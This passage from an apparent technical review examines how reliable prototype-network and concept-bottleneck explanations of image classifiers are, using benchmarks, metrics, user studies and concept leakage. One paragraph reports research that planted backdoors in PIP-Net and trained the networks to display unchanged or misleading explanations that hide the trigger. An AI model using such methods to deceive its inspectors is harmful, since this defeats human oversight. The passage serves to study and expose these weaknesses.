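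The accuracy figures don't isolate the effect of misalignment either. The attack targets one prototype but can alter most of the picture, including the wings and tail that other prototypes match. ProtoTree lost the most accuracy, 12.1 points, although its strongest match lost only 6.5% of its score. This may be partly because it combines matches in a decision tree, where a different result at one node sends the image down another branch.

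The pixel changes were also large, with a limit of 0.4, about 13 times the limit in the stomach experiment if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The benchmark therefore shows how much the surroundings can affect a match when someone deliberately changes the pixels, but not how much they usually do.

To reduce the problem, Sacha and colleagues pass each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region blanked out, and penalise any difference between the two score maps. They also cover random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise. ProtoPNet's activation change fell from 23.7% to 1.7% with no loss of accuracy, but the second pass lengthened training by about 40%.

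Covering rectangles, the less demanding half of the method, alone reduced ProtoPNet's figure to 5.0% on birds and raised accuracy to 78.6%. On cars, it left the figure at 28.3%, but adding the penalty reduced it to 1.3%. Too strong a penalty can reduce accuracy, as it did with ProtoTree, whose accuracy on birds fell to 72.4% at the highest setting. ProtoPool hardly improved with any combination.

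### Car prototypes in a bird classifier

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested how closely a prototype's picture is tied to the classification. They used ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a *vision transformer*, which divides an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. They trained it on birds, replaced its prototypes with the nearest vectors from photographs of cars, and then readjusted the final weights.

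Averaged over five runs on the whole test set, accuracy on birds fell only from 87.2% to 85.7% with the best of three backbones. With the other two, it fell from 86.1% to 83.6% and from 84.5% to 77.8%. In one explanation, the most important evidence that a bird is a least auklet is that its eye resembles a car's headlight, with a resemblance score of 3.23 out of 4.

If a headlight can replace a bird patch with so little loss in performance, the network depends on much less of a prototype than its picture suggests. A person who sees a patch of an eye may assume that the network responds to eyes, when a bright round shape on a dark background might be enough. The manipulation does require full access to the network, and anyone would notice cars in a bird classifier, since an ordinary ProtoViT displays birds.

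Baniecki and Biecek also planted *backdoors* in PIP-Net, hidden rules that change the output when a small mark appears in a corner of the image. They used photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of bones. In one version, they trained the network to give the same explanation with or without the mark. In another, they trained it to display different and misleading evidence. The mark changed the prediction for 75% to 91% of images in the first version and 78% to 97% in the second, depending on the backbone and dataset.

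These rates count changed predictions, not how often the explanations hid the mark. On that question, the paper measures how far the explanations moved and gives selected examples, including failures in which the explanation highlighted the mark. When the explanation does hide the mark, a person inspecting prototypes one by one could approve all of them and never find the backdoor, because the displayed patches come from images without the mark.

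### Failures without an attacker

Crafted noise and sabotaged networks are rare outside research, and Hoffmann and colleagues call the stomach result "not overly surprising". Their other experiment involves no attack and tests the opposite direction of their condition, whether patches that look alike to a person are also alike for the network.

They randomly chose 100 of the 200 bird species and compressed all the photographs of those species as JPEG files at 20% quality. JPEG compression discards detail and leaves traces that people barely notice. They trained ProtoPNets on the mixed collection with the same three backbones, then compared the scores for compressed and uncompressed versions of each test photograph.

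In the printed examples, a prototype matches the right part of the bird in the compressed photograph with a high score, but the score drops sharply for the uncompressed version. The researchers selected these examples too. In the three photographs they examined more closely, the order of the strongest prototypes also changed, so the scores did not all fall by the same proportion.

The accuracy figures cover the full test set:

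| Test photographs | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same species compressed as in training | 80.2% | 82.1% | 81.1% |
| None compressed | 44.8% | 46.1% | 49.6% |

The photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both rows, so the whole loss comes from the species whose photographs were compressed in training. If those species make up half of the test images, accuracy on them fell by 63 to 72 percentage points. The networks had learned to use the traces of compression as evidence of the species. Their explanations showed heads and wings, and nothing in them indicated that the compression mattered.

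This setting is also artificial, because the compression was heavy and coincided perfectly with the species. But something similar can happen when data come from several sources, for example if a specialist clinic supplies most of the scans that show a disease and uses a different scanner. Baniecki and Biecek give examples of medical images with features that coincide with the diagnosis without causing it. A viewer would be unlikely to notice that the network had responded to such a feature, because the explanation would outline a plausible part of the scan.

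Developers can reduce this problem by randomising a clue during training, but only if they have thought of that clue. Hoffmann and colleagues retrained the networks with half the images of every species randomly compressed, which made the scores less erratic but did not fully solve the problem. Accuracy was then 76.3% to 77.7% on uncompressed photographs and slightly lower on the mixed set.

Hoffmann and colleagues write that ProtoPNet's decisions are usually understandable, and they do not dispute that prototypes are useful in general. They tested only ProtoPNet and only birds, where people can easily spot a strange match. They expect more serious consequences in medicine. They suspect that other kinds of noise, such as those in MRI and ultrasound images, would have similar effects, but did not test this.

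People's low ratings of matches in ordinary photographs also suggest that the gap between human and network similarity exists even without an attack. Elhadri and colleagues still list both this gap and spatial misalignment as open problems in the field.

### Networks that process each part alone

One remedy is to limit how much of the image each vector depends on. Carmichael and colleagues do this in PixPNet by restricting the backbone so that each vector has a small receptive field. They then base the highlighted region on the receptive field instead of stretching a map of scores. They report accuracy competitive with that of other prototype networks.

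In a vision transformer, information from every patch can reach every other patch within a few layers. *Keeping Parts Honest* measures how much existing vision transformers rely on this exchange by feeding each explained region through the network without the rest of the image. Accuracy on birds fell from 82.9% to 42.6% for a transformer version of ProtoPNet, and from 82.5% to 0.7% for ProtoViT.

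Part of such a loss may arise because the networks had never processed isolated regions. The researchers therefore retrained the last layers on these regions. ProtoPNet recovered only to 54.3%, and ProtoViT to 15.4%. But PDiscoFormer, which divides objects into parts, fell from 88.8% to 55.9% and then recovered to 85.1%, so it had relied on the surroundings but could do nearly as well without them after retraining.

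The researchers also painted over one part at a time with the image's average colour. ProtoPNet's evidence for the missing parts was still 83.7% of its original value. The researchers attribute this to the rest of the image, but some of the evidence may remain because ProtoPNet's scores never reach zero, even for a blank patch. The reverse test, which removed the other parts and left one intact, avoids this problem. The evidence for the intact part changed by 49.0%, without any adversarial noise.

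Their own network, IsoPartFormer, divides an object into six parts and processes each separately. Some information lies in the relation between two parts, so the network also computes a term for each pair from those two parts alone. The total for a species is the sum of up to six part terms and 15 pair terms. The network was 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points less accurate on birds, aircraft and cars than a version that mixes information freely.

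The contributions that IsoPartFormer assigned to parts predicted well what happened when the researchers removed those parts, with a rank correlation of 0.94. No other network had a correlation above 0.34. Someone reading one part of this explanation can therefore be fairly confident that its score comes from that part.

IsoPartFormer's decisions were still not easy to predict. In a pilot study based on HIVE's tasks, 33 participants predicted its choice 51.5% of the time, compared with 46.5% for ProtoViT and 33.3% for PDiscoFormer. The researchers report a significant difference only between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer.

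## Automatic scores and ratings for single prototypes

Testing explanations on people is slow and expensive, so researchers who design a new prototype network often score its prototypes automatically. Many of these scores rely on CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs in which people have labeled up to 15 body parts per bird, such as the beak, crown and tail. When a prototype matches a patch of a photograph, a program can look up which labeled parts lie inside that patch.

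### Purity, consistency and stability

Nauta and colleagues introduced *purity* with PIP-Net. It measures whether the patches that best match a prototype show the same body part. For a prototype p, take the ten training patches with the highest scores, and let nₐ be the number that contain part a. Then

purity(p) = (largest nₐ) / 10

If eight of the ten patches contain the beak and two contain the wing, the purity is 0.8. Only the most frequent part counts, so the score would be the same if the other two patches showed a wing and a branch. The patches need to be small, since patches that covered the whole bird would all contain the beak.

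Qihan Huang and colleagues proposed the *consistency* and *stability* scores in 2023. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) describes consistency as whether a prototype repeatedly matches the same marked part in test images of its own species. Stability is whether it still matches that part when the image changes slightly, for example when random noise is added.

Such counts can be turned into a score for a whole network by averaging the prototypes' shares or by counting the prototypes whose share reaches a threshold. Suppose one network has four prototypes that land on their most frequent part in 100%, 80%, 70% and 70% of images, while all four prototypes in a second network do so in 80% of images. Both networks average 80%. With a threshold of 80%, the first network scores 50% and the second 100%. With a threshold of 85%, the first scores 25% and the second 0%. The choice of threshold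 can therefore decide which network scores higher. It also decides whether a prototype that lands on the beak in 8 of 10 images counts as fully consistent or not consistent at all.

A prototype can be stable without being consistent. If it lands on the beak in half of the images and on the tail in the other half, and noise never moves it, it gets a perfect stability score even though nobody could say which part it stands for. All three measures also assume that the patch shows what the network responded to, and the tests of spatial misalignment call that assumption into question.

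### How the networks score

The table combines purity scores from *Personalized Interpretability* with consistency and stability scores from Carretero and colleagues, all on a scale of 0 to 100. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet so that species can share them. LucidPPN separates a part's colour from its shape.

| Network | Purity | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
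| ProtoPNet | 44 | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoTree | 13 | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPShare | 43 | 9.9 | 58.8 |
| ProtoPool | 35 | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| PIP-Net | 63 or 92 | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| LucidPPN | – | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | – | 50.5 | 75.9 |

The measures rank the methods differently. ProtoPShare has almost the same purity as ProtoPNet but about a third of its consistency, and ProtoPool has lower purity than ProtoPNet but higher consistency. One likely reason is that purity covers only the ten best matches in the training images, while consistency covers test images in which the match may be much weaker. The figures also come from several publications that did not all use the same backbone.

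Purity depends heavily on the backbone. PIP-Net scores 63 with ResNet-50 and 92 with the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) ran PIP-Net on DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, which they kept frozen, and got a purity of only 47.0. Their own method scored 54.5 on the same backbone, which is clearly better than PIP-Net's 47.0 but far below the 92 published for PIP-Net with ConvNeXt-Tiny.

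Carretero and colleagues warn against generalising from their consistency and stability results, because only one of their five datasets has the necessary annotations. They also suggest that LucidPPN's high consistency may come partly from its training, which uses outlines of body parts produced by another model. If so, the score would partly measure how well LucidPPN copied the outlines, and would not show that it can find meaningful parts without them, even if its prototypes land on the same parts very reliably. PIP-Net's high stability may have a similar explanation, since its training rewards the network for assigning two altered versions of a patch to the same prototype.

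Accuracy is a poor substitute for these scores. OPAL makes the prototypes compete for each position in the image and takes each prototype's score from its single best position. Removing both mechanisms reduced accuracy only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but reduced consistency from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* compares ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net using the same backbone and the same 7 × 7 grid. It reports low consistency for all three. PIP-Net scores slightly higher than the others, but far below its published purity.

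The low figures depend partly on an unusual formula, which averages the shares of a prototype's matches that fall on each part it covers. A prototype that lands on the beak in nine images and on the wing in one gets (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, the same as one that splits its matches equally between the two. If the average also includes parts that the prototype never covers, one that lands only on the beak gets 1/15, or about 0.07. These numbers are therefore not comparable with those in the table. The example pictures in the paper still support its conclusion. A prototype's meaning was often easy to guess from one image, but the closest training patch then showed something else.

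### Ratings from participants

*Personalized Interpretability* introduces YoursProtoP, a method for repairing PIP-Net prototypes that mix two visual features. A program looks for prototypes whose patches form two separate groups in the network's representations. A user then labels each patch as concept A, concept B or something else. The method copies the prototype and trains each copy to respond to one of the two concepts.

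Fifty-four people tried this, 18 each for birds, cars and pets, and each reviewed ten prototypes. The table shows how many prototypes they judged inconsistent, how many of the split prototypes they found more consistent than before, and how often two participants gave a patch the same label.

| Images | Inconsistent before | More consistent after | Agreement between participants |
|---|---|---|---|
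| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

The bird prototypes that the program selected had an average purity of 84, yet participants judged nearly all the ones they saw to be inconsistent. This is possible because purity only measures whether the patches share a marked body part. Ten patches that all include the throat would have perfect purity, even if some show mainly a red throat and others mainly a brown head, which a person would see as two different things.

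For pets, participants often disagreed about which patches belonged together. *Personalized Interpretability* suggests that these prototypes contained more than two concepts, so a choice between A and B did not fit them well. Whatever the cause, a single consistency score would hide the disagreement.

The study has two weaknesses. Participants saw only prototypes that the program had flagged, so their answers don't show whether they would have accepted the others. They also judged splits that followed their own labels, with no random split for comparison.

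Splitting raised the purity of the ten selected bird prototypes from 84 to 90. Both figures appear to cover only those prototypes, but the paper lists them beside averages for other networks, which makes YoursProtoP look purer than PIP-Net as a whole. The paper also cites a higher purity, 92, for PIP-Net with the same backbone.

Pardyl and colleagues ran a larger study, in which 120 people each answered 42 questions about birds, cars and a collection of objects with labelled parts. They compared their method, DisParQ, with PIP-Net and with CFM, which names its concepts using a list of words. DisParQ assigns each position in an image to exactly one of 1,024 learned concepts and uses at most 16 concepts per image.

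For half the questions, participants saw the patches that best matched one prototype and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly they all showed the same feature. DisParQ's prototypes received significantly higher ratings than those of PIP-Net or CFM. For the other half, participants chose which of four regions in a new image corresponded to the prototype. They were right 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for CFM, compared with 25% for guessing.

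The location task is more informative than a rating because it has a correct answer. If participants see ten patches of wheels and then find the wheel in a new photograph, they have understood something about what the network will match. But even with the best method, people chose the wrong region almost a third of the time.

The study is also less general than its number of participants makes it look. Each of the three versions of the questionnaire had seven prototypes per method for each kind of question, so the comparison depends on about 21 prototypes per method for the ratings and another 21 for the locations. The researchers tested significance across participants, so other people would probably give similar answers about these prototypes, but other prototypes might produce different results.

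### Consistent prototypes with misleading weights

None of these scores includes the weights that turn matches into a decision. Imagine two networks that share the same three prototypes, a red crown, a barred wing and a pale throat. Each prototype lands on its own body part in every image, whatever noise anyone adds, so both networks have perfect purity, consistency and stability. They differ only in two of the weights for "woodpecker". On one photograph, the scores and weights are:

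| Prototype | Score | Weight for woodpecker, network 1 | Weight for woodpecker, network 2 | Weight for finch, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crown | 0.9 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Barred wing | 0.8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pale throat | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **3.4** | **0.85** | **1.8** |

The first network predicts the woodpecker and the second predicts the finch. A person who sees the strong matches to a red crown and a barred wing might expect a woodpecker from both. In the second network, the weak match to the throat contributes as much to the finch's total as the strong match to the crown, because the throat's weight is three times as large.

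ProtoPNet can also end up with negative weights, although its developers tried to avoid them. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* started the weights for other species at 0 instead of −0.5, but after training on birds, ProtoPNet still had about 25 negative weights for every 100 positive ones, and ProtoPool had about 54. PIP-Net had none because its design doesn't allow them. A participant who correctly identifies a beak in one of ProtoPool's prototypes can't tell from the picture whether the beak raises or lowers the total.

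The same comparison counted how many prototypes respond to an image with at least a tenth of the strongest score. On average, a bird photograph activated 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes, 168 of ProtoPool's 205 and 68 of PIP-Net's 858. Even 68 is far more than an explanation usually shows, although many of PIP-Net's 68 may have no weight for the predicted species.

OPAL avoids the problem in the invented example by fixing the weights in advance. Each species has five prototypes that count equally, and the model predicts the species with the largest sum, so a reader doesn't need to know any weights to follow the prediction. But the 1,000 prototypes for the 200 species compete at every position, so a prototype's score depends on all the others. A head match can become weaker because another species' prototype fits the same head better, and the head prototype's own patches would not show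 this.

DisParQ combines its concepts in a more complicated way. For each concept in an image, it also records an *attribute*, a code for how that concept looks there, such as what type of wheel a car has. A small neural network then combines the concepts, their positions and their attributes into one description of the image, from which a classifier predicts the class.

Removing the attributes lowered accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. Pardyl and colleagues also found that the attributes of a single concept tend to group by class. A participant can therefore correctly recognise a concept as a wheel even though the model's decision depends on the kind of wheel, which the attribute records. They also caution that visually coherent concepts may encode spurious correlations, as a tree bark concept would in a network that identifies woodpeckers.

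### Removing a part from a synthetic bird

*Keeping Parts Honest* checked IsoPartFormer more directly by comparing a part's stated importance with the effect of removing it. In a photograph, however, painting over a beak leaves an unnatural patch that may itself affect the network. FunnyBirds, which Robin Hesse and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this problem by using computer-generated birds, so researchers can render the same bird again without its beak. The dataset has 50 classes built from 26 different parts, with 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

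Suppose an explanation attributes 60% of a decision to the beak, 30% to the wing and 10% to the tail, but removing the beak lowers the predicted class's score by 0.5, removing the wing by 3, and removing the tail by 1.5. The explanation ranks the parts in the wrong order, even if every prototype matches the right part in every image. Purity, consistency and stability scores would not detect this error.

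Removing one part at a time can miss parts that the network uses. If either the beak or the wing is enough to identify the bird, removing only one doesn't change the result, so both seem unimportant. Researchers would also have to remove the two together to see their effect.

Pardyl and colleagues do something similar in DisParQ by deleting a concept from the description of an image and recalculating the prediction. They added up the drops from deleting each concept that supported the prediction. In their examples, the four most important concepts accounted for 56% to 100% of that total. At the lower end, a list of four recognisable parts would leave out almost half of the measured effect.

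The YoursProtoP paper used FunnyBirds to check automatically whether splitting a prototype works. It took the ten patches that best matched a prototype, counted the different combinations of bird parts in them, and defined *pattern purity* as 1 divided by that number. A prototype whose patches show two combinations scores 0.5.

Splitting made the parts clearer by increasing pattern purity, most of all in the first few splits, but the network as a whole became less accurate as the number of splits grew. On real birds, accuracy remained at 84.3% after ten splits.

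A prototype with a high purity score can still be hard to interpret. In one of the successful splits on FunnyBirds, the original prototype responded to legs, sometimes together with a red wing. After the split, one prototype represented a leg and the other a red wing with a leg. Both count as pure because pattern purity treats a repeated combination as one pattern, but a person might still wonder whether the second prototype responds to the wing, the leg or both.

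Splitting a prototype also changes how the prototypes combine, because the method gives the two new prototypes new weights in the final layer and trains those weights for one pass through the data. Participants in the user study rated the patches before and after a split but did not judge whether the network's decisions had become easier to follow.

### Part scores and whole decisions

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* comes closest to comparing the behaviour of the parts with that of the whole. The researchers slightly changed the brightness, contrast and colour of each image, added noise, blur and JPEG compression, and recorded how the rankings of prototypes and classes changed. When they removed prototypes without a clear link to one class from ProtoPNet, the ranking of the remaining prototypes became slightly more stable on birds and cars, but the classifications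 did not. In ProtoPool, too, a more stable ranking of prototypes did not necessarily mean a more stable ranking of classes.

In PIP-Net, by contrast, the strongest prototypes often changed order because their scores were very similar, yet the predicted class remained relatively stable. A reader who saw the order change might wrongly conclude that the decision was fragile.

Accuracy and part scores can also move in opposite directions. Pardyl and colleagues tested ProtoQuant, another prototype method, with an unchanged backbone and with one further trained on bird species. The further training raised ProtoQuant's first-stage accuracy on birds from 80.1% to 89.1%, but lowered a measure of how well its prototypes corresponded to single body parts from 44.0 to 16.3. The features that helped most with classification apparently did not match the parts people had marked.

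These comparisons concern only the networks' outputs, and none of the four papers from 2025 and 2026 tested whether higher purity, consistency or stability helps people predict a decision. The experiments by Davoodi and colleagues allow only a rough comparison, because just two of the networks in the table above also appeared in their test of full decisions. ProtoPool has higher consistency than ProtoPNet (35.7 compared with 28.3), but participants predicted only 49% of its decisions, compared with 96% of ProtoPNet's. Two networks are too few to establish a relationship, and the display of class numbers may explain part of the gap.

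## Named concepts that carry more than their names say

A *concept bottleneck model* uses concepts that people have named in advance, such as "black wing", whereas people who judge prototypes have to work out what each patch stands for. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built image classifiers of this kind from two components. A large *concept network* turns the image into one value per concept, typically between 0 and 1, and a much smaller *final classifier* predicts the class from those values alone.

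Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no concepts to identify 200 bird species, and ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. Their data include the right answer for every concept, so they could score each concept separately by how often the concept network got it right. The average error for the bird concepts was 3.1% to 3.4%. Even if the values are accurate and nothing else reaches the final classifier, a person who reads them knows everything that went into the decision only if a value of 0.91 for "black wing" carries information about nothing but the wing.

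### Two species with black wings

Suppose that species A and species B both have black wings. The concept network gives "black wing" a value of 0.91 for every photograph of A and 0.97 for every photograph of B. With any threshold below 0.91, the concept counts as present in all of them, so its accuracy is 100%. The final classifier calculates 100 × (value − 0.94) and converts the result s into a probability of species B with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ):

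| Photograph | Value of "black wing" | Probability of B | Probability of B if the value is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 0.91 | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Species B | 0.97 | 95.3% | 99.8% |

The model tells species A and B apart perfectly by the values it gives for a feature they share. A person who reads "black wing: 0.91" will take it as a fairly confident judgement about the wing, but the number also identifies the species, which is called *leakage*. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 removes the difference, and the model then calls every bird B. So when a person looks at a photograph of A and correctly confirms that its wing is definitely black, the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

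Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms of leakage using mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In *task leakage*, the value of a concept reveals more about the class than the true label of that concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Here Ĉᵢ is the model's value for concept i, Cᵢ is the true label and Y is the class. If the two species are equally common, the true label "black wing" provides 0 bits of information about which one a photograph shows, because the label is always "yes". The model's value provides 1 bit, which is enough to identify the species.

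In *inter-concept leakage*, the value reveals more about a different concept, j, than the true label does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

This would happen if "black wing" were 0.97 for birds with long beaks and 0.91 for birds with short ones. The comparison with the true labels is necessary because some concepts occur together. If black-winged birds tend to have long beaks, even a perfect label for the wing carries some information about the beak.

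Outside invented examples, researchers can only estimate these quantities, since the values are continuous and some newer models represent each concept by a long list of numbers. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), which develops such a measure, traces leakage to concept lists that leave out something relevant to the class. Leakage can also occur with complete lists, though, and how the developers train the model makes a difference:

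- In *independent* training, the final classifier learns from the true concept labels and never encounters the model's own values.
- In *sequential* training, the developers finish the concept network before the final classifier learns from its values.
- In *joint* training, both learn together, and a number λ sets how much errors about concepts count relative to errors about the class.

With a small λ, the concept network can reduce the total error by shifting its values slightly to encode the class. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a network that makes "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so both concepts are correct. The class is encoded in the difference between the two values, so checking one concept at a time won't reveal it.

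### Odd and even numbers from irrelevant concepts

Joint training rewards the concept network for encoding the class, but leakage can also happen without that reward. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used images of handwritten digits from which they had removed every four and five. Their two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", so both were false for every image, and a network that always gave low values would have had perfect concept accuracy. They trained the concept network first, then trained a second network to predict from its values whether a digit was odd or even. The true concept labels are useless for this task, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

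This happens because the value for "is a four" depends on how far an image is from the network's boundary between "four" and "not four". Two images can both be clearly not fours and still differ in that distance, which reflects their shape. In this experiment, these values closely followed the main way the images varied, and that one dimension is enough to tell odd digits from even 86% of the time.

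Mahinpei and colleagues then replaced the concepts with meaningless ones, each a random weighted sum of the pixels with a random cut-off between yes and no. With ten random concepts, yes-or-no labels correctly predicted whether a digit was odd or even 73.3% of the time, and the network's fractional values did so 82.7% of the time. With 100, the figures were 78.3% and 92.4%. Restricting the values to 0 and 1 therefore removed much of the extra information. But because even meaningless labels reached 78%, high accuracy in a concept bottleneck model is not evidence that its concepts are relevant.

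They also tested what happens when a relevant concept is missing. In an artificial dataset, three numbers are each positive or negative at random, and the task is to say whether at least two are positive. Someone who knows only the first two signs can be sure of the answer when those signs match and has to guess when they differ, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. (The paper puts the limit at about 83%, but its own classifier, trained on the two true labels, reached 75%.) A jointly trained model with only those two concepts was right more than 90% of the time.

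The researchers measured how well each concept's value predicted each sign, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the model had only two of the three concepts, their values scored 0.97 and 0.98 for their own signs, so both would have passed a part-level test. But they also scored about 0.75 for the missing third sign. When the model had all three concepts, each value still scored about 0.65 for the signs it was not supposed to represent, even though the concepts were independent.

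### One concept in place of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, jointly trained models for the knee X-rays with only one concept each. They compared each model with a classifier that received the true value of the same concept. On grades from 0 to 3, the classifiers had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, whichever concept they used. With all ten concepts, the error was 0.42.

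A single jointly trained value, whatever its name, carried nearly as much information about the grade as all ten together. Sequential and independent training mostly gave errors close to those from the true values. Margeloiu and colleagues reported errors for the grade but not for the concepts, so the experiment does not show how recognisable the single concepts remained.

They also made *saliency maps*, which colour the pixels that most affect a value. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. They caution that existing methods for making these maps may not suit such models. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) suggests another possible cause, the bird labels. Koh and colleagues had used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept labels, even if the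 photograph hides the leg. A network can then do well on "leg color" by recognising the species from any part of the bird.

Looking at one map can be more misleading than looking at several. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that concepts with similar values often have similar maps. For a photograph of a sparrow, the maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill were alike. Someone who saw only the breast map might conclude that the network had used the right pixels, without realising that it had used the same ones for the bill.

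### What happens when someone corrects a concept

A user who notices that a concept has the wrong value can correct it, and the final classifier then updates its prediction. Koh and colleagues call this *intervention*. It also tests the model as a whole, because a model that uses its concepts as their names suggest should become more accurate as users supply more true values.

On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a jointly trained model with λ at 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with true ones slightly increased the error. Koh and colleagues concluded that accuracy on the concepts and on the task is not enough to predict how well a model will respond to correction.

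Another of their experiments shows this without any leakage into the concepts. They replaced the final classifier, a small neural network, with a weighted sum. For the independent and sequential models, the concept network stayed the same, so every concept was exactly as accurate as before. The grades were also similarly accurate, but corrections helped less, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. Only the way the concepts were combined had changed, so no test of the concepts could have predicted the difference.

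Havasi and colleagues compared *soft* models, which pass fractions to the final classifier, with *hard* models, which pass only zeros and ones. For the birds, they counted how often a model got all 112 concepts right at once:

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
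| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Requiring every concept in a list to be correct is much stricter than averaging accuracy over concepts. A network that is about 97% accurate on each of 112 concepts would get the whole list right for only 3% of photographs if its errors were independent.

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 raised species accuracy by 7.3 points and left concept accuracy unchanged. The concept values apparently carried more information about the species, which didn't show in their accuracy but did show when the concepts were corrected. The soft models with sequential or joint training became less accurate as Havasi and colleagues supplied true concepts, and these models still misclassified birds when every concept was right. The hard models and the soft independent model improved.

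The comparison between hard and soft models is less clear. The hard model's concept network trained for 150 passes through the bird photographs, while the soft models' networks trained for 60, which may explain why the hard model got more concepts right. The hard models also had a more powerful final classifier.

A correction can fail even without leakage. A final classifier trained on values such as 0.91 and 0.97 may respond badly to an exact 1 because it never encountered one in training. The problem was worse in Koh and colleagues' bird models because the final classifier received raw scores without fixed limits, so the researchers had to choose an extreme score to stand for "yes". When they trained a joint model on probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but its error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

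These tests used a program that looked up the true concepts in the dataset, with no people involved, so the results assume users who never make mistakes. They also don't show whether a person could predict what a correction will do.

### Removing leakage and its costs

Hard concepts are the most direct remedy. In the example with black wings, they would leave the model unable to distinguish A from B. But they reduce accuracy, even when the list of concepts is complete, as it was for Havasi and colleagues' birds. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to predicting the concepts separately. If a network can't determine whether an animal has fur or scales, it may give each a 50% probability. Treating the two as unrelated then implies a 25% probability that the animal has both. A soft model can learn during training that such values mean one or the other.

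*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) proposes keeping soft values but producing them by Monte-Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off. Havasi and colleagues keep hard concepts and predict them in sequence, so that each prediction takes the earlier ones into account. For example, a prediction of fur can rule out scales. This method had the best concept accuracy in the table, and its species accuracy was within a point of the best soft model's.

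Predicting concepts in sequence takes more computation and makes the explanation harder to read. On a second task, scoring hospital patients' risk from their vital signs, each pass through the training data took 173 seconds instead of 27. A concept's probability also depends on the concepts before it, much as a rule in an ordered list depends on the rules above it. Correcting one concept can also change the estimates for others, including earlier ones.

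When the list of concepts is incomplete, developers can add a *side channel*, a route for information that the named concepts leave out. Havasi and colleagues added 100 unnamed yes-or-no concepts for the birds and 20 for the patients. With these, hard models trained on part of the list matched the accuracy of soft joint models. To show how much a model needs the side channel, they defined a completeness score:

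completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

The numerator is the information the named concepts C provide about the class Y, and the denominator is the information the concepts and the image X together provide about Y. A score of 1 means the image adds nothing. At 0.6, the concepts account for 60% of the available information, so a reader who understands all of them is still missing the other 40%.

Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel might also carry information about the named concepts, so that correcting one would no longer have a clean effect. Havasi and colleagues found that corrections still worked, though somewhat less well on birds when the model had only one or two groups of named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues had less success when they gave a soft model an extra unnamed value for the missing third sign. The value did not reliably come to represent that sign, and the named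 values kept leaking. Havasi and colleagues may have had better results because they allowed only zeros and ones.

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are rarely complete, and a model without the concept "scales" may be unable to recognise reptiles unless the information gets through some other way. He calls leakage *benign* if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections. To encourage this, he proposes training models to classify well when all their concepts have been replaced with true values.

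This would make the models more useful, but their concept values would still be hard to read. A model can respond perfectly to corrected concepts and still use the difference between 0.91 and 0.97 when nobody corrects them. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That is true if a full explanation must include everything relevant to the class. But a hard model without a side channel uses only the named concepts to make its decision, so a reader can see what it used, even if the decision is worse.

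### Concepts without labels

Labelling concepts is expensive, so some models learn their own, and people must then work out what they mean. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could do this for their Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM). Seventy-two participants each answered 18 questions about concepts from LCBM and from an earlier method, BotCL. In the *intruder* task, they picked out the one image that did not belong in a set representing a concept. They also chose images to complete sets and named sets of images.

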